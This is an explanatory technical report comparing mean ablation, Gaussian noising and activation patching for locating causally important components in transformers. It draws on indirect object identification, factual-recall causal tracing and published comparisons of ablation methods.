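# Mean ablation, Gaussian noising and activation patching as ways to locate causally important components in transformers

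## Components, interventions and causal effects

Mean ablation, Gaussian noising and activation patching are methods for finding which parts of a transformer cause a particular behaviour. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do by working out their internal computations. In all three, a researcher alters values inside the network while it processes a prompt and measures how much the output changes. The methods differ in what replaces the original values, and that choice affects which parts look important.

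Researchers intervene on a network to find out whether it uses the information it contains. An older approach, which only observes the network, trains a small classifier to read some property, such as grammatical gender, off the network's internal values. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* that a successful classifier shows that the information exists somewhere in the network, but not that the network uses it.

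### The transformer as a running sum

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then adds to every token's vector, and these running sums make up the residual stream.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe the computation in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with twelve layers and twelve attention heads per layer. Attention layer *i* takes the stream *xᵢ* as input, sums the outputs of its heads into *yᵢ*, and updates the stream to *xᵢ + yᵢ*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then adds its own output in the same way. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a final matrix convert the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax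 function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. A head "attends to" a token when its weight on that token is large. An MLP block processes each position separately and consists of many neurons, each with a single number as its activation. "Component" means a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

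Because everything goes through the same sum, a change to any component normally affects every component downstream (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Replacing the output of a head in the first layer, for example, changes the input to all eleven later layers. An early component therefore has far more routes to the output than a late one.

### The indirect object identification task

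Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

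Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections responsible for a given behaviour. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and four of those classes appear repeatedly in later work.

*Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They read this signal from the second "John" and use it to steer the name mover heads' attention away from that name. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. *Negative name mover heads* work much like name mover heads but with the sign reversed, so they make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may lower the model's confidence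 and so avoid a high training loss when it is wrong.

Duplicate token heads affect the answer through the S-inhibition heads, which in turn affect it through the name movers. Only the name movers and negative name movers affect the logits more or less directly.

### Replace, rerun, measure

Every experiment of this kind has the same form. Take a component whose activation on a prompt *x* is *a(x)*. Put some other value *v* in its place, let the network compute everything downstream from there, and compare a metric *m* with and without the change:

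effect = *m*(output with *a(x)* replaced by *v*) − *m*(output with *a(x)* left alone)

The researcher repeats this for every component, averages over many prompts and looks for large effects. In mean ablation, *v* is the component's average activation over many inputs. In Gaussian noising, it is the original value plus random noise, usually applied to the token embeddings. In activation patching, it is the component's activation on a second, matched prompt. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is an altered version for which the answer changes or the behaviour fails.

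Three metrics are common:

- Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here logit(Mary) − logit(John).
- Probability is the share the model gives to the correct answer, P(Mary).
- KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean run: the sum, over all tokens, of P_clean × log(P_clean / P_changed).

A logit difference is also the logarithm of the odds between the two names. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". Its average probability for "Mary" is only 49%, because it also assigns probability to the rest of the vocabulary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares metrics and corruption methods across several tasks. It rescales the logit difference so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted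 run and 1 to full recovery of the clean run's value.

The choice of metric can change the result. Components add to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so a head's contribution is roughly a fixed number of logits. Its effect on a probability depends on where that probability started. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same two extra logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probability also can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda swapped a name in the IOI prompt, the model's probability for the original answer fell to 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. As a result, they missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability, but found both with logit difference.

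Logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve when nothing has restored the right answer. On a corrupted prompt, the model often strongly favors the wrong name. A replacement that simply damages the network flattens the output and lowers the wrong name's logit, which improves the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this metric most, but advise checking the individual logits. KL divergence is the least selective of the three metrics because it counts any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the names.

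### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics about how causes act through intermediate steps. In its standard example, a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

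To measure the direct effect, one can hold the mediator constant. No such trick isolates the indirect effect in a nonlinear system, as Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains. His solution was to give the mediator the value it would have had under the treatment and leave the treatment itself out. Write *y(x, z)* for the outcome with input *x* and mediator value *z*, and *z(x)* for the value that the mediator takes by itself on input *x*. For a change of input from *x₀* to *x₁*, Pearl's definitions, which *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) states as differences between expected outcomes, come to this:

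- total effect = *y(x₁, z(x₁)) − y(x₀, z(x₀))*
- direct effect = *y(x₁, z(x₀)) − y(x₀, z(x₀))*
- indirect effect = *y(x₀, z(x₁)) − y(x₀, z(x₀))*

The last line is only a thought experiment for a patient, but anyone can run it on a neural network. Vig and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio of its probability for "he" to its probability for "she". The ratio was about 0.14, and changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 13.1. This is the total effect, which they report as a proportional change because the ratio varies so much between sentences. To measure the direct effect, they fed in "man" but held one component, such as a neuron, at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron its "man" value. This last procedure is the same as activation patching.

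In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. A transformer is not linear, so the sum can differ from the total. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves *y(x₁, z(x₁)) − y(x₁, z(x₀))*, which is the effect of the same mediator swap measured on the other prompt. This equals the indirect effect only if the component's influence doesn't depend on what the rest of the network is doing. In their longer treatment, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) found that the sum came close to the total anyway, which they called surprising. Their finding concerns gender bias in a handful of models and isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

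### Two terms with two meanings

Vig and colleagues use "indirect effect" differently from much of the circuits literature. In their work, the cause is a change to the input and the component is the mediator. The indirect effect includes all of the change's effect that passes through the component, whether it then reaches the logits directly or through later layers.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, use the other meaning. They study attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2", and they treat the change to the head as the cause and the later components as mediators. They measure the total effect by replacing the head's output and letting everything downstream recompute. They measure the direct effect by making the replacement only at the very end, so that it can't affect any later component. They measure the indirect effect by replacing the output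 as usual and then restoring the original at the very end, so that only the changes in later components remain. Gould and colleagues' total effect of a head is what Vig and colleagues call the indirect effect through it, given the same replacement value.

The gap between the readings can be large. For one successor head in the model Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues measured what share of the head's help in predicting text came from prompts that called for a successor. Using mean ablation for all three measures, they found a share of about 38% by direct effect, 27% by total effect and 6.5% by indirect effect. Wang and colleagues also call an effect indirect when another head mediates it, but they count a path through MLP blocks as direct, so the second meaning has variants. From here on, "indirect effect" has the first meaning, the part of an input change's effect that passes through a given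 component, by whatever route it continues.

"Noising" has two meanings, even in papers that share an author. For Zhang and Nanda, Gaussian noising adds normally distributed random noise to the embeddings of key tokens. For Heimersheim and Nanda, noising means patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, without adding random noise, and denoising means patching clean activations into a corrupted run. The usual experiment with random noise corrupts the embeddings and then restores clean activations one component at a time, which is a kind of *denoising* in Heimersheim and Nanda's terms. This report therefore uses "Gaussian noising" only for added random noise, and calls the two directions of patching corrupted-into-clean and clean-into-corrupted.

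### What a high score leaves open

A large effect means that the output depends on a component, but the output on an IOI prompt depends on many things. The network has to turn tokens into usable representations, process English grammar, predict that a name should come next and determine which name. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly observe that, with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", ablating an activation will change the output if that activation matters for *any* of the information in the prompt, including its language.

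Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. IOI requires such a head, but so does every other sentence in which a name comes next, so they would not count it as part of the IOI circuit. In this case, logit difference excludes the head because its boosts to "Mary" and "John" cancel.

A component that scores high may carry the behaviour under study or something that every behaviour needs, and subtracting logits does not easily settle which is true of the first MLP block. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well on IOI after every ablation except that of the first block. Zhang and Nanda, studying factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, found large effects in the first three layers but set them aside on the grounds that the first MLP block strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. Vig and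 colleagues found their strongest neuron effects in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. Those neurons may represent gender in particular, or they may represent the identity of the word "man", from which the model gets gender along with everything else it knows about the word.

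## How mean ablation works and what its score measures

Mean ablation substitutes the same average for every prompt, so the average carries no information about the particular prompt being tested. A large drop in performance may occur because the model depends on information that the average lacks, or because the average itself disrupts later layers.

### From activations to a score

The researcher first picks a reference distribution, the set of inputs to average over. They run the intact model on a large sample from it, record the component's output at every token and take the mean. For a component whose activation at token position *j* is *aⱼ(x)*, this gives

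*μⱼ* = average of *aⱼ(x′)* over inputs *x′* from the reference distribution

On each test prompt *x*, they then overwrite *aⱼ(x)* with *μⱼ* and measure the change in the output. Li and Janson (2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*) did this for all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts and scored each component by the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's. From here on, "loss" means this divergence.

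Averaging separately at each position works well when all prompts have the same layout. When prompts differ in length, few reach the last positions. If only one prompt has a 21st token, the average there is that prompt's own activation, and substituting it removes nothing. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They left the first position unchanged because it holds a padding token that is identical in every prompt, and attention heads may attend to it by default when no other token stands out. A single average over every position avoids the problem of unequal lengths, but it also erases any positional information the component contributes.

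Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros instead of its average. Wang and colleagues considered this first and found the results noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and they suggest that later components may rely on a component's usual average as a constant offset. For example, if a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, any information about the prompt is in the variation around 10. Mean ablation removes only that variation, whereas zero ablation also removes the constant 10 that was always available to later layers.

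Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random from the reference distribution. Unlike a zero or an average, the replacement is a value the component actually produces, but it comes from a different prompt.

A simple case shows how the three compare. Let the component output a single number with average *μ* and variance *σ²*, let later layers pass it on linearly, and measure the squared error in the output. The expected errors are then proportional to:

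- mean ablation: *σ²*
- zero ablation: *σ² + μ²*
- resample ablation: *2σ²*

Resampling produces, on average, twice the squared error of mean ablation because the original value and its substitute both vary. For a neuron with average 10 and variance 1, the average squared error is 1 for mean ablation, 101 for zero ablation and 2 for resampling. If the neuron's average is zero, mean and zero ablation are the same.

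Real models are not linear, but some measurements follow this pattern. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, ablated random subsets of attention neurons, the individual numbers inside a head before it writes to the residual stream. Most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. When half of them were ablated in the language model Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% if their activations were replaced with averages and to 48.0% if they were replaced with zeros. Replacing them with activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text lowered accuracy to between 17.9% and 27.0%. In a vision transformer, zeros and averages gave results that did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

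### The reference distribution decides what goes missing

Wang and colleagues state that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference distribution and keeps information that is constant. Suppose a head's output is the sum of two parts, one encoding "a name goes here" and the other "the name is Mary". Averaging the output over prompts with random names turns the second part into a mixture of many names but leaves the first part unchanged.

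For IOI, Wang and colleagues used a reference distribution of prompts with the same sentences but three unrelated random names, as in "When Mary and John went to the office, Alice gave a book to". No name repeats in these prompts, so their average doesn't contain the repetition signal that the duplicate token heads produce. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would preserve that signal, and ablating the heads would remove too little.

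They also computed a separate average for each of their 15 sentence templates. The same token position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so an average across templates would mix these roles. Ablating a head this way removes its information about the names and the fact that one of them repeats, but keeps its usual contribution to the grammar of the sentence and to predicting that a name comes next.

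Ablating with a mean over general text removes far more information. Pochinkov and colleagues used The Pile, a large, varied text collection, because they wanted to measure general performance rather than performance on one task. Almost everything varies across such text, including the topic, the grammatical role of each position and whether a name should come next. Ablating a component with this average on an IOI prompt can remove all of that information. A component that signals that a name should come next could then score high, although it could score close to zero with Wang and colleagues' average. Both experiments are called mean ablation, so a score means little without knowing the reference distribution.

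Li and Janson's version falls between the two. They averaged over IOI prompts, which keeps the repetition signal, but mixed the templates, which loses some of the grammatical information. Their summary figures hardly changed when they instead averaged over prompts with random distinct names. But those figures cover all 156 components, so a large change in the few heads that handle repetition could easily go unnoticed.

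*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows the same dependence in a transformer whose algorithm is known in advance, because a tool called *Tracr* compiled its weights from a program. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each token. This connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resample ablation, because the replacement prompt has the same positions. So even when the program is known, the correct circuit depends on the ablation method.

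### Deletion and spoofing

A well-chosen reference distribution controls which information is removed, but the substitute can still cause damage. Li and Janson use *deletion* for the loss of information about the prompt that later layers would have used, and *spoofing* for the damage the substitute causes. The substitute can make the model treat the prompt as a different one. It can also conflict with the outputs of the remaining components, giving later layers a combination that did not occur in training and that they cannot reliably process.

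Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, *x* and *x′*, and two labels. One component carries all the information about which input is present. The intact model outputs probabilities (1, 0) on *x* and (0, 1) on *x′*. If the component's information is removed, the model should ideally output (0.5, 0.5), for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from *x′* while the model processes *x*, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The model loses the same information in both cases, so the extra loss is due entirely to spoofing.

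Resample ablation routinely makes this kind of substitution. Mean ablation doesn't insert an activation from a specific wrong input, but the average can still be a value that the component never produces. Pochinkov and colleagues found neurons whose activations cluster around two values. The average for such a neuron can fall between the clusters, and later layers may not process it as "unknown".

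Li and Janson argue that an importance score should measure only deletion, because spoofing depends on the researcher's choice of substitute and not on the information the component carried. By that standard, a high mean-ablation score may mean that the component is important, or only that later layers handle its average output badly.

### The least damaging constant

Optimal ablation is designed to minimise spoofing. It replaces the component's output with a constant, as zero and mean ablation do, but chooses the constant *c\** that minimises *g(c)*, the model's expected loss over the task's prompts when the component's output is fixed at *c*.

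No replacement that does not depend on the prompt can do less damage. To prove this, let *C* be any replacement, fixed or random, that is statistically independent of the prompt.

1. Because *C* is independent of the prompt, the expected loss given *C = c* is just *g(c)*.
2. The overall expected loss is therefore the average of *g(C)* over the values that *C* takes.
3. Every one of those values satisfies *g(c) ≥ g(c\*)*, so their average is at least *g(c\*)*.

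Zero ablation sets *C* to 0, mean ablation sets it to the component's average activation, and resample ablation draws it from the component's activations on other prompts. The result covers all three, but not methods whose substitute depends on the prompt. Adding noise is one such method, because the noised activation keeps part of the original. Patching from a matched prompt is another, because that prompt usually shares most of its words with the clean one.

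The constant used in optimal ablation contains no information about the prompt, so missing information can't explain why any of the three methods causes more loss than optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss to spoofing. The optimal constant may still cause some spoofing, since perhaps no value of the component is perfectly neutral.

No formula gives the optimal constant, so the search for it starts from the task average and adjusts it by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same method with up to 1,000 training steps per constant. If the downstream computation were linear and the loss were squared error, the search would return the task average. Mean ablation would then be optimal, so how much the optimal constant improves on it gives some idea of how badly the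 linear assumption fails.

Optimal ablation misses anything a component contributes identically to every training prompt, because the constant can supply it. These prompts all belong to one task, so a head that always adds "a name comes next", and nothing else, would have an optimal-ablation loss of zero on IOI. That result is defensible if the question is which information about the prompt matters, but it doesn't show that the model could do without the head's output.

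### What the comparison on IOI found

Li and Janson measured the loss for each of the 156 components under six replacements. Their benchmark was activation patching from a matched prompt, the same sentence with random distinct names. They consider it the best earlier way to estimate the effect of deleting a component where a suitable prompt exists, because the shared words keep the substituted activation consistent with the rest of the network.

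| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt patching | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

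For the median component, then, about two thirds of the mean-ablation loss comes from spoofing, and nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation loss.

The problem seems to be worse near the top of the list. Averaged over all components, the mean-ablation loss is more than eleven times the optimal-ablation loss, compared with three times for the median component. Components with large losses dominate an average, so the gap must be wider among them. Spoofing could therefore account for much of a component's high rank under mean ablation, although the affected components can't be identified from these summary figures.

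The correlation of 0.825 looks more reassuring than it should. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. The usual version, Spearman's, is

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. With 156 components, a correlation of 0.825 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 27 places. Unrelated orderings would differ by about 64 places, and optimal ablation's 0.907 corresponds to about 19. Mean ablation clearly does recover much of the overall ordering.

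Most of that ordering concerns components that hardly matter. In a network of 156 components, a researcher usually wants to know about the first ten or twenty, and Spearman's formula gives them no extra weight. If the top ten components in the matched-prompt ranking were swapped with the next ten, the two top-ten lists would have no component in common, yet the correlation between the original and altered rankings would still be 0.997. A correlation of 0.825 is therefore possible whether the top-ten lists are identical or completely different, so one would have to compare them directly.

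The benchmark also doesn't show which method is right, because a high correlation means that a method resembles matched-prompt patching, including in its errors. Li and Janson themselves argue that matched prompts cause some spoofing. For example, patching a name mover head from a prompt about Alice and Bob will push the model towards a name that doesn't appear in the original sentence.

Their experiments with whole circuits agree with the single-component results. In these experiments, they keep a circuit and ablate everything outside it, so spoofing from many components can accumulate. They used an automated search to find circuits with 1,000 connections between components, and the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best under mean ablation. They also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. With the other replacements, including the mean, the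 search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the hand-found one. With optimal ablation, a circuit of the same size could improve on it by only 29%.

The trained constants can help with anything common to all IOI prompts, but they can't encode which of the two names is correct in a given prompt. The more natural interpretation is Li and Janson's, that the circuit found by hand already worked well and the averages outside it were disrupting it.

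### The case for resampling instead

The best-known objections to mean ablation come from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier proposal for testing explanations of neural networks. Researchers often ablate a component to check that it doesn't matter for some behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing* suggests this should mean that the component's activations carry no information relevant to the task, even if the network depends on their general size and spread. The network can't be expected to ignore the activations altogether, since filling them with enormous numbers would wreck almost any behaviour. Resample ablation tests for task-relevant information directly, because it preserves the activations' spread and breaks only their link with the current input. Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network, in which the component's output is constant.

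Redwood Research sees three ways this can go wrong. The first is that replacing activations with zeros or averages can take the model off-distribution, to activations unlike any it normally produces.

Second, they can change measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a model that estimates quantities happens to give larger answers when an irrelevant module is set to its average value. Ablating the module would hurt performance on inputs where the model already guesses too high and improve it on inputs where the model guesses too low. Neither result would be evidence about the module's normal role.

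The third objection is that a constant removes variation the model relies on, which can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose a network normally uses module A but learned in training to switch to module B whenever A outputs zero. If A's average output is zero, mean ablation triggers the switch and performance barely drops. Resampling A instead supplies a plausible but wrong output. The network uses it and makes mistakes, which reveals its dependence on A. The mean ablation score can therefore be too high when the average disrupts later layers and too low when it triggers a backup.

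Li and Janson accept that substitute values can mislead the network, but their analysis weakens the first objection as an argument for resampling. Activations in a network largely determine one another, and a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from others in its layer. Changing one activation alone therefore produces a combination that the network would almost never generate, even if the new value is ordinary in isolation. An ordinary value can also do more harm than a strange one if it gives the network plausible but wrong information about the prompt. On IOI, resampling caused a higher average loss than mean ablation, and nearly as high a loss as zero ablation.

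Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. If a component has no bearing on a task, resampling it should not hurt performance, so resampling is a demanding test of a claim that something is irrelevant. It is a poor measure of how much a relevant component contributes, because the drop in performance includes the effect of feeding the model misleading information. The test can also miss errors. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports experiments on synthetic problems with known answers in which some incorrect explanations passed, because resampling made the model better on some inputs and worse on others, and the changes cancelled out in the average.

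### When the replacement changes the conclusion

When an effect is strong, the choice between these methods may not matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a model picks up "off-by-one addition" from examples in which every sum is one too high. It averages the outputs of the heads under study at the "=" sign over 100 ordinary additions. Replacing the heads' outputs with those averages, with zeros, or with values tailored to each example reduced accuracy at off-by-one addition to 0% and raised accuracy at ordinary addition to 100%. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits across six tasks using zero ablation and found that their conclusions held with mean ablation.

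Smaller effects are more likely to depend on the choice of ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one band of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that band than circuits from other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two of the models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

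Mean ablation can also be too weak to separate the groups a researcher wants to compare. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports a pilot on a small reasoning model, using competition mathematics problems and matched sets of five heads. The versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads, so the main experiments used zero ablation instead. In the paper, a large drop under zero ablation counts only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are removed completely, not as a measure of their normal effect.

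## How Gaussian noising works and what it disturbs

Gaussian noising usually corrupts the input, rather than a component as mean ablation does. Researchers then look for components whose clean activations restore the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, which they called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters.

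### Three runs on one prompt

Causal tracing processes the same prompt three times. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model then usually fails to answer "Seattle".
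3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. Everything downstream recomputes from there.

The noise is a separate normally distributed number for every coordinate of the embedding. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is three times that of token embeddings across a sample of text. With *P* for the probability of the right answer in each run, the total and indirect effects become:

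- total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)
- indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

Averaging the indirect effect over many facts gives the average indirect effect, the score that causal tracing reports for each token position and layer.

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew and drew the noise ten times for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoration also worked in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the prediction is computed from there. The strong effect at the subject, well before the model produces its answer, was new.

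Restoring only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points in the middle layers, while restoring only the attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single layer had almost no effect.

To test whether the effect of restoring clean states depended on the MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer but held the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs produced no such pattern. They hypothesised that middle MLP layers take in the subject's identity and add facts about it, which attention in later layers carries to the end of the prompt. One exception was the fact about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters,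 where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last word of the name.

As a second test of causal tracing, Meng and colleagues (2022) edited the weights of a single middle MLP layer to make the model give a new answer, and the edits worked well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that this success is little evidence that tracing finds where facts are stored. If it did, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is largest. Across 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing may still correctly identify where information flows while the model answers, but successful edits can't confirm that.

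### Noise on the prompt and noise on a component

Researchers can also add noise directly to a component's output, without restoring anything, and score the component by the damage the noise does. In the linear example where mean ablation does damage of *σ²*, the variance of the component's output, adding noise of variance *τ²* does damage of *τ²*, regardless of what the output encodes. Even a component whose output never changes would get a high score if later layers responded strongly to it. Scaling the noise to the spread of each component's output helps. In the linear case, noise with a standard deviation of *3σ* does damage of *9σ²*, so it ranks components exactly as mean ablation does.

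*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) adds noise directly to a model's activations to test whether the model can detect it, rather than to locate a behaviour. The test is whether the model can tell which of two sentences the perturbation affected.

The name "causal tracing" doesn't reliably identify the method either. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using it, because some researchers apply it to any patching of clean activations into a corrupted run. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses it for the reverse, replacing a token and patching the resulting activations into the clean run. In this report, it means only Meng and colleagues' procedure.

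### How much noise is enough

Adding noise of three standard deviations to an embedding raises the variance of each coordinate from *σ²* to *σ² + 9σ² = 10σ²*, so the original contributes only a tenth of it. The noise doesn't erase the token's identity, though, because GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 coordinates, and a weak signal spread over that many is easy to detect.

If embeddings were unrelated random vectors, the dot product of the noisy embedding with the original would average 1600σ². Its dot product with any other token's embedding would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 126σ². A detector that compared the noisy embedding with every entry in the vocabulary would therefore nearly always pick the right token. Real embeddings are more alike, so the detector would do worse, but much of the information would survive in a form the network was not trained to use.

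Li and Janson class noise as only a partial ablation. In their tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL, the right answer still had an average probability of 12.3% with noise, compared with 8.7% when a trained constant carrying no information about the subject's identity replaced the subject's embeddings.

The noise level affects how much of the subject the model can still use. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise from three standard deviations to one, the total effect became very small, so restoring any component could recover little. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations worked but gave smaller effects, as expected, since its standard deviation is only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings. They considered the overall pattern robust to the form of the noise, as long as there was enough noise.

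Heimersheim and Nanda are more worried, calling the method highly sensitive to the noise level and reporting that the model can recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. They credit this finding to Zhang and Nanda, whose comparison uses three standard deviations throughout, so there is little evidence that a slight reduction is enough. Noise levels do vary between papers, though. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues give a value of 0.025, chosen to match the size of the model's embeddings, while Hase and colleagues give 0.094.

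The threefold rule is still used on newer models, where the noise sometimes has little effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies the rule in models with 64 layers and divides the recovered effect by the total effect of the noise. In some conditions that total is close to zero, which would produce very large ratios, so the paper caps the most extreme values. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of many MLP sub-networks, and keeps only facts for which the clean and noisy runs differ enough. These precautions are sensible because recovery can't be measured where the noise did no damage, but they also mean that the results describe the prompts on which the noise worked.

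### The comparison with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda tested whether a more natural corruption than Gaussian noise would pick out the same components. They used token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for related ones of the same length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence, with its own answer. For both kinds of corruption, they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, so only the corruption differed. They tested GPT-2 models from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, none with more than about 6 billion parameters.

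"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" tests factual recall with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. With token replacement, the peak barely stood out, whether measured by probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. The gap was similar in the smaller GPT-2 large.

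Part of this difference may be harmless. Noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, so the measured effect of restoring an activation includes recovering all of that. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the restored activation only has to supply what distinguishes the two landmarks, but it also has to shift the model's output away from "Rome". Even so, the token replacement results alone would hardly have suggested that the model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers.

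On IOI, they corrupted the second "John", either adding noise or replacing it with "Mary", and restored one attention head at a time over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table gives each head as layer and number, both counted from zero.

| Metric | Detected with both corruptions | Only with token replacement | Only with noise |
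|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

The lists of heads from Gaussian noising and token replacement differ for every metric, but only by one head with logit difference. Noising detected that head, 3.0, which is a duplicate token head in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while token replacement missed it. With the other two metrics, noising missed an S-inhibition head (8.10) and a name mover head (9.9).

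Gaussian noise and token replacement both missed the other two name movers on every metric. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, both methods detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, and nothing else, using logit difference. In this task, which words were corrupted mattered more than whether they were corrupted with noise or replacement.

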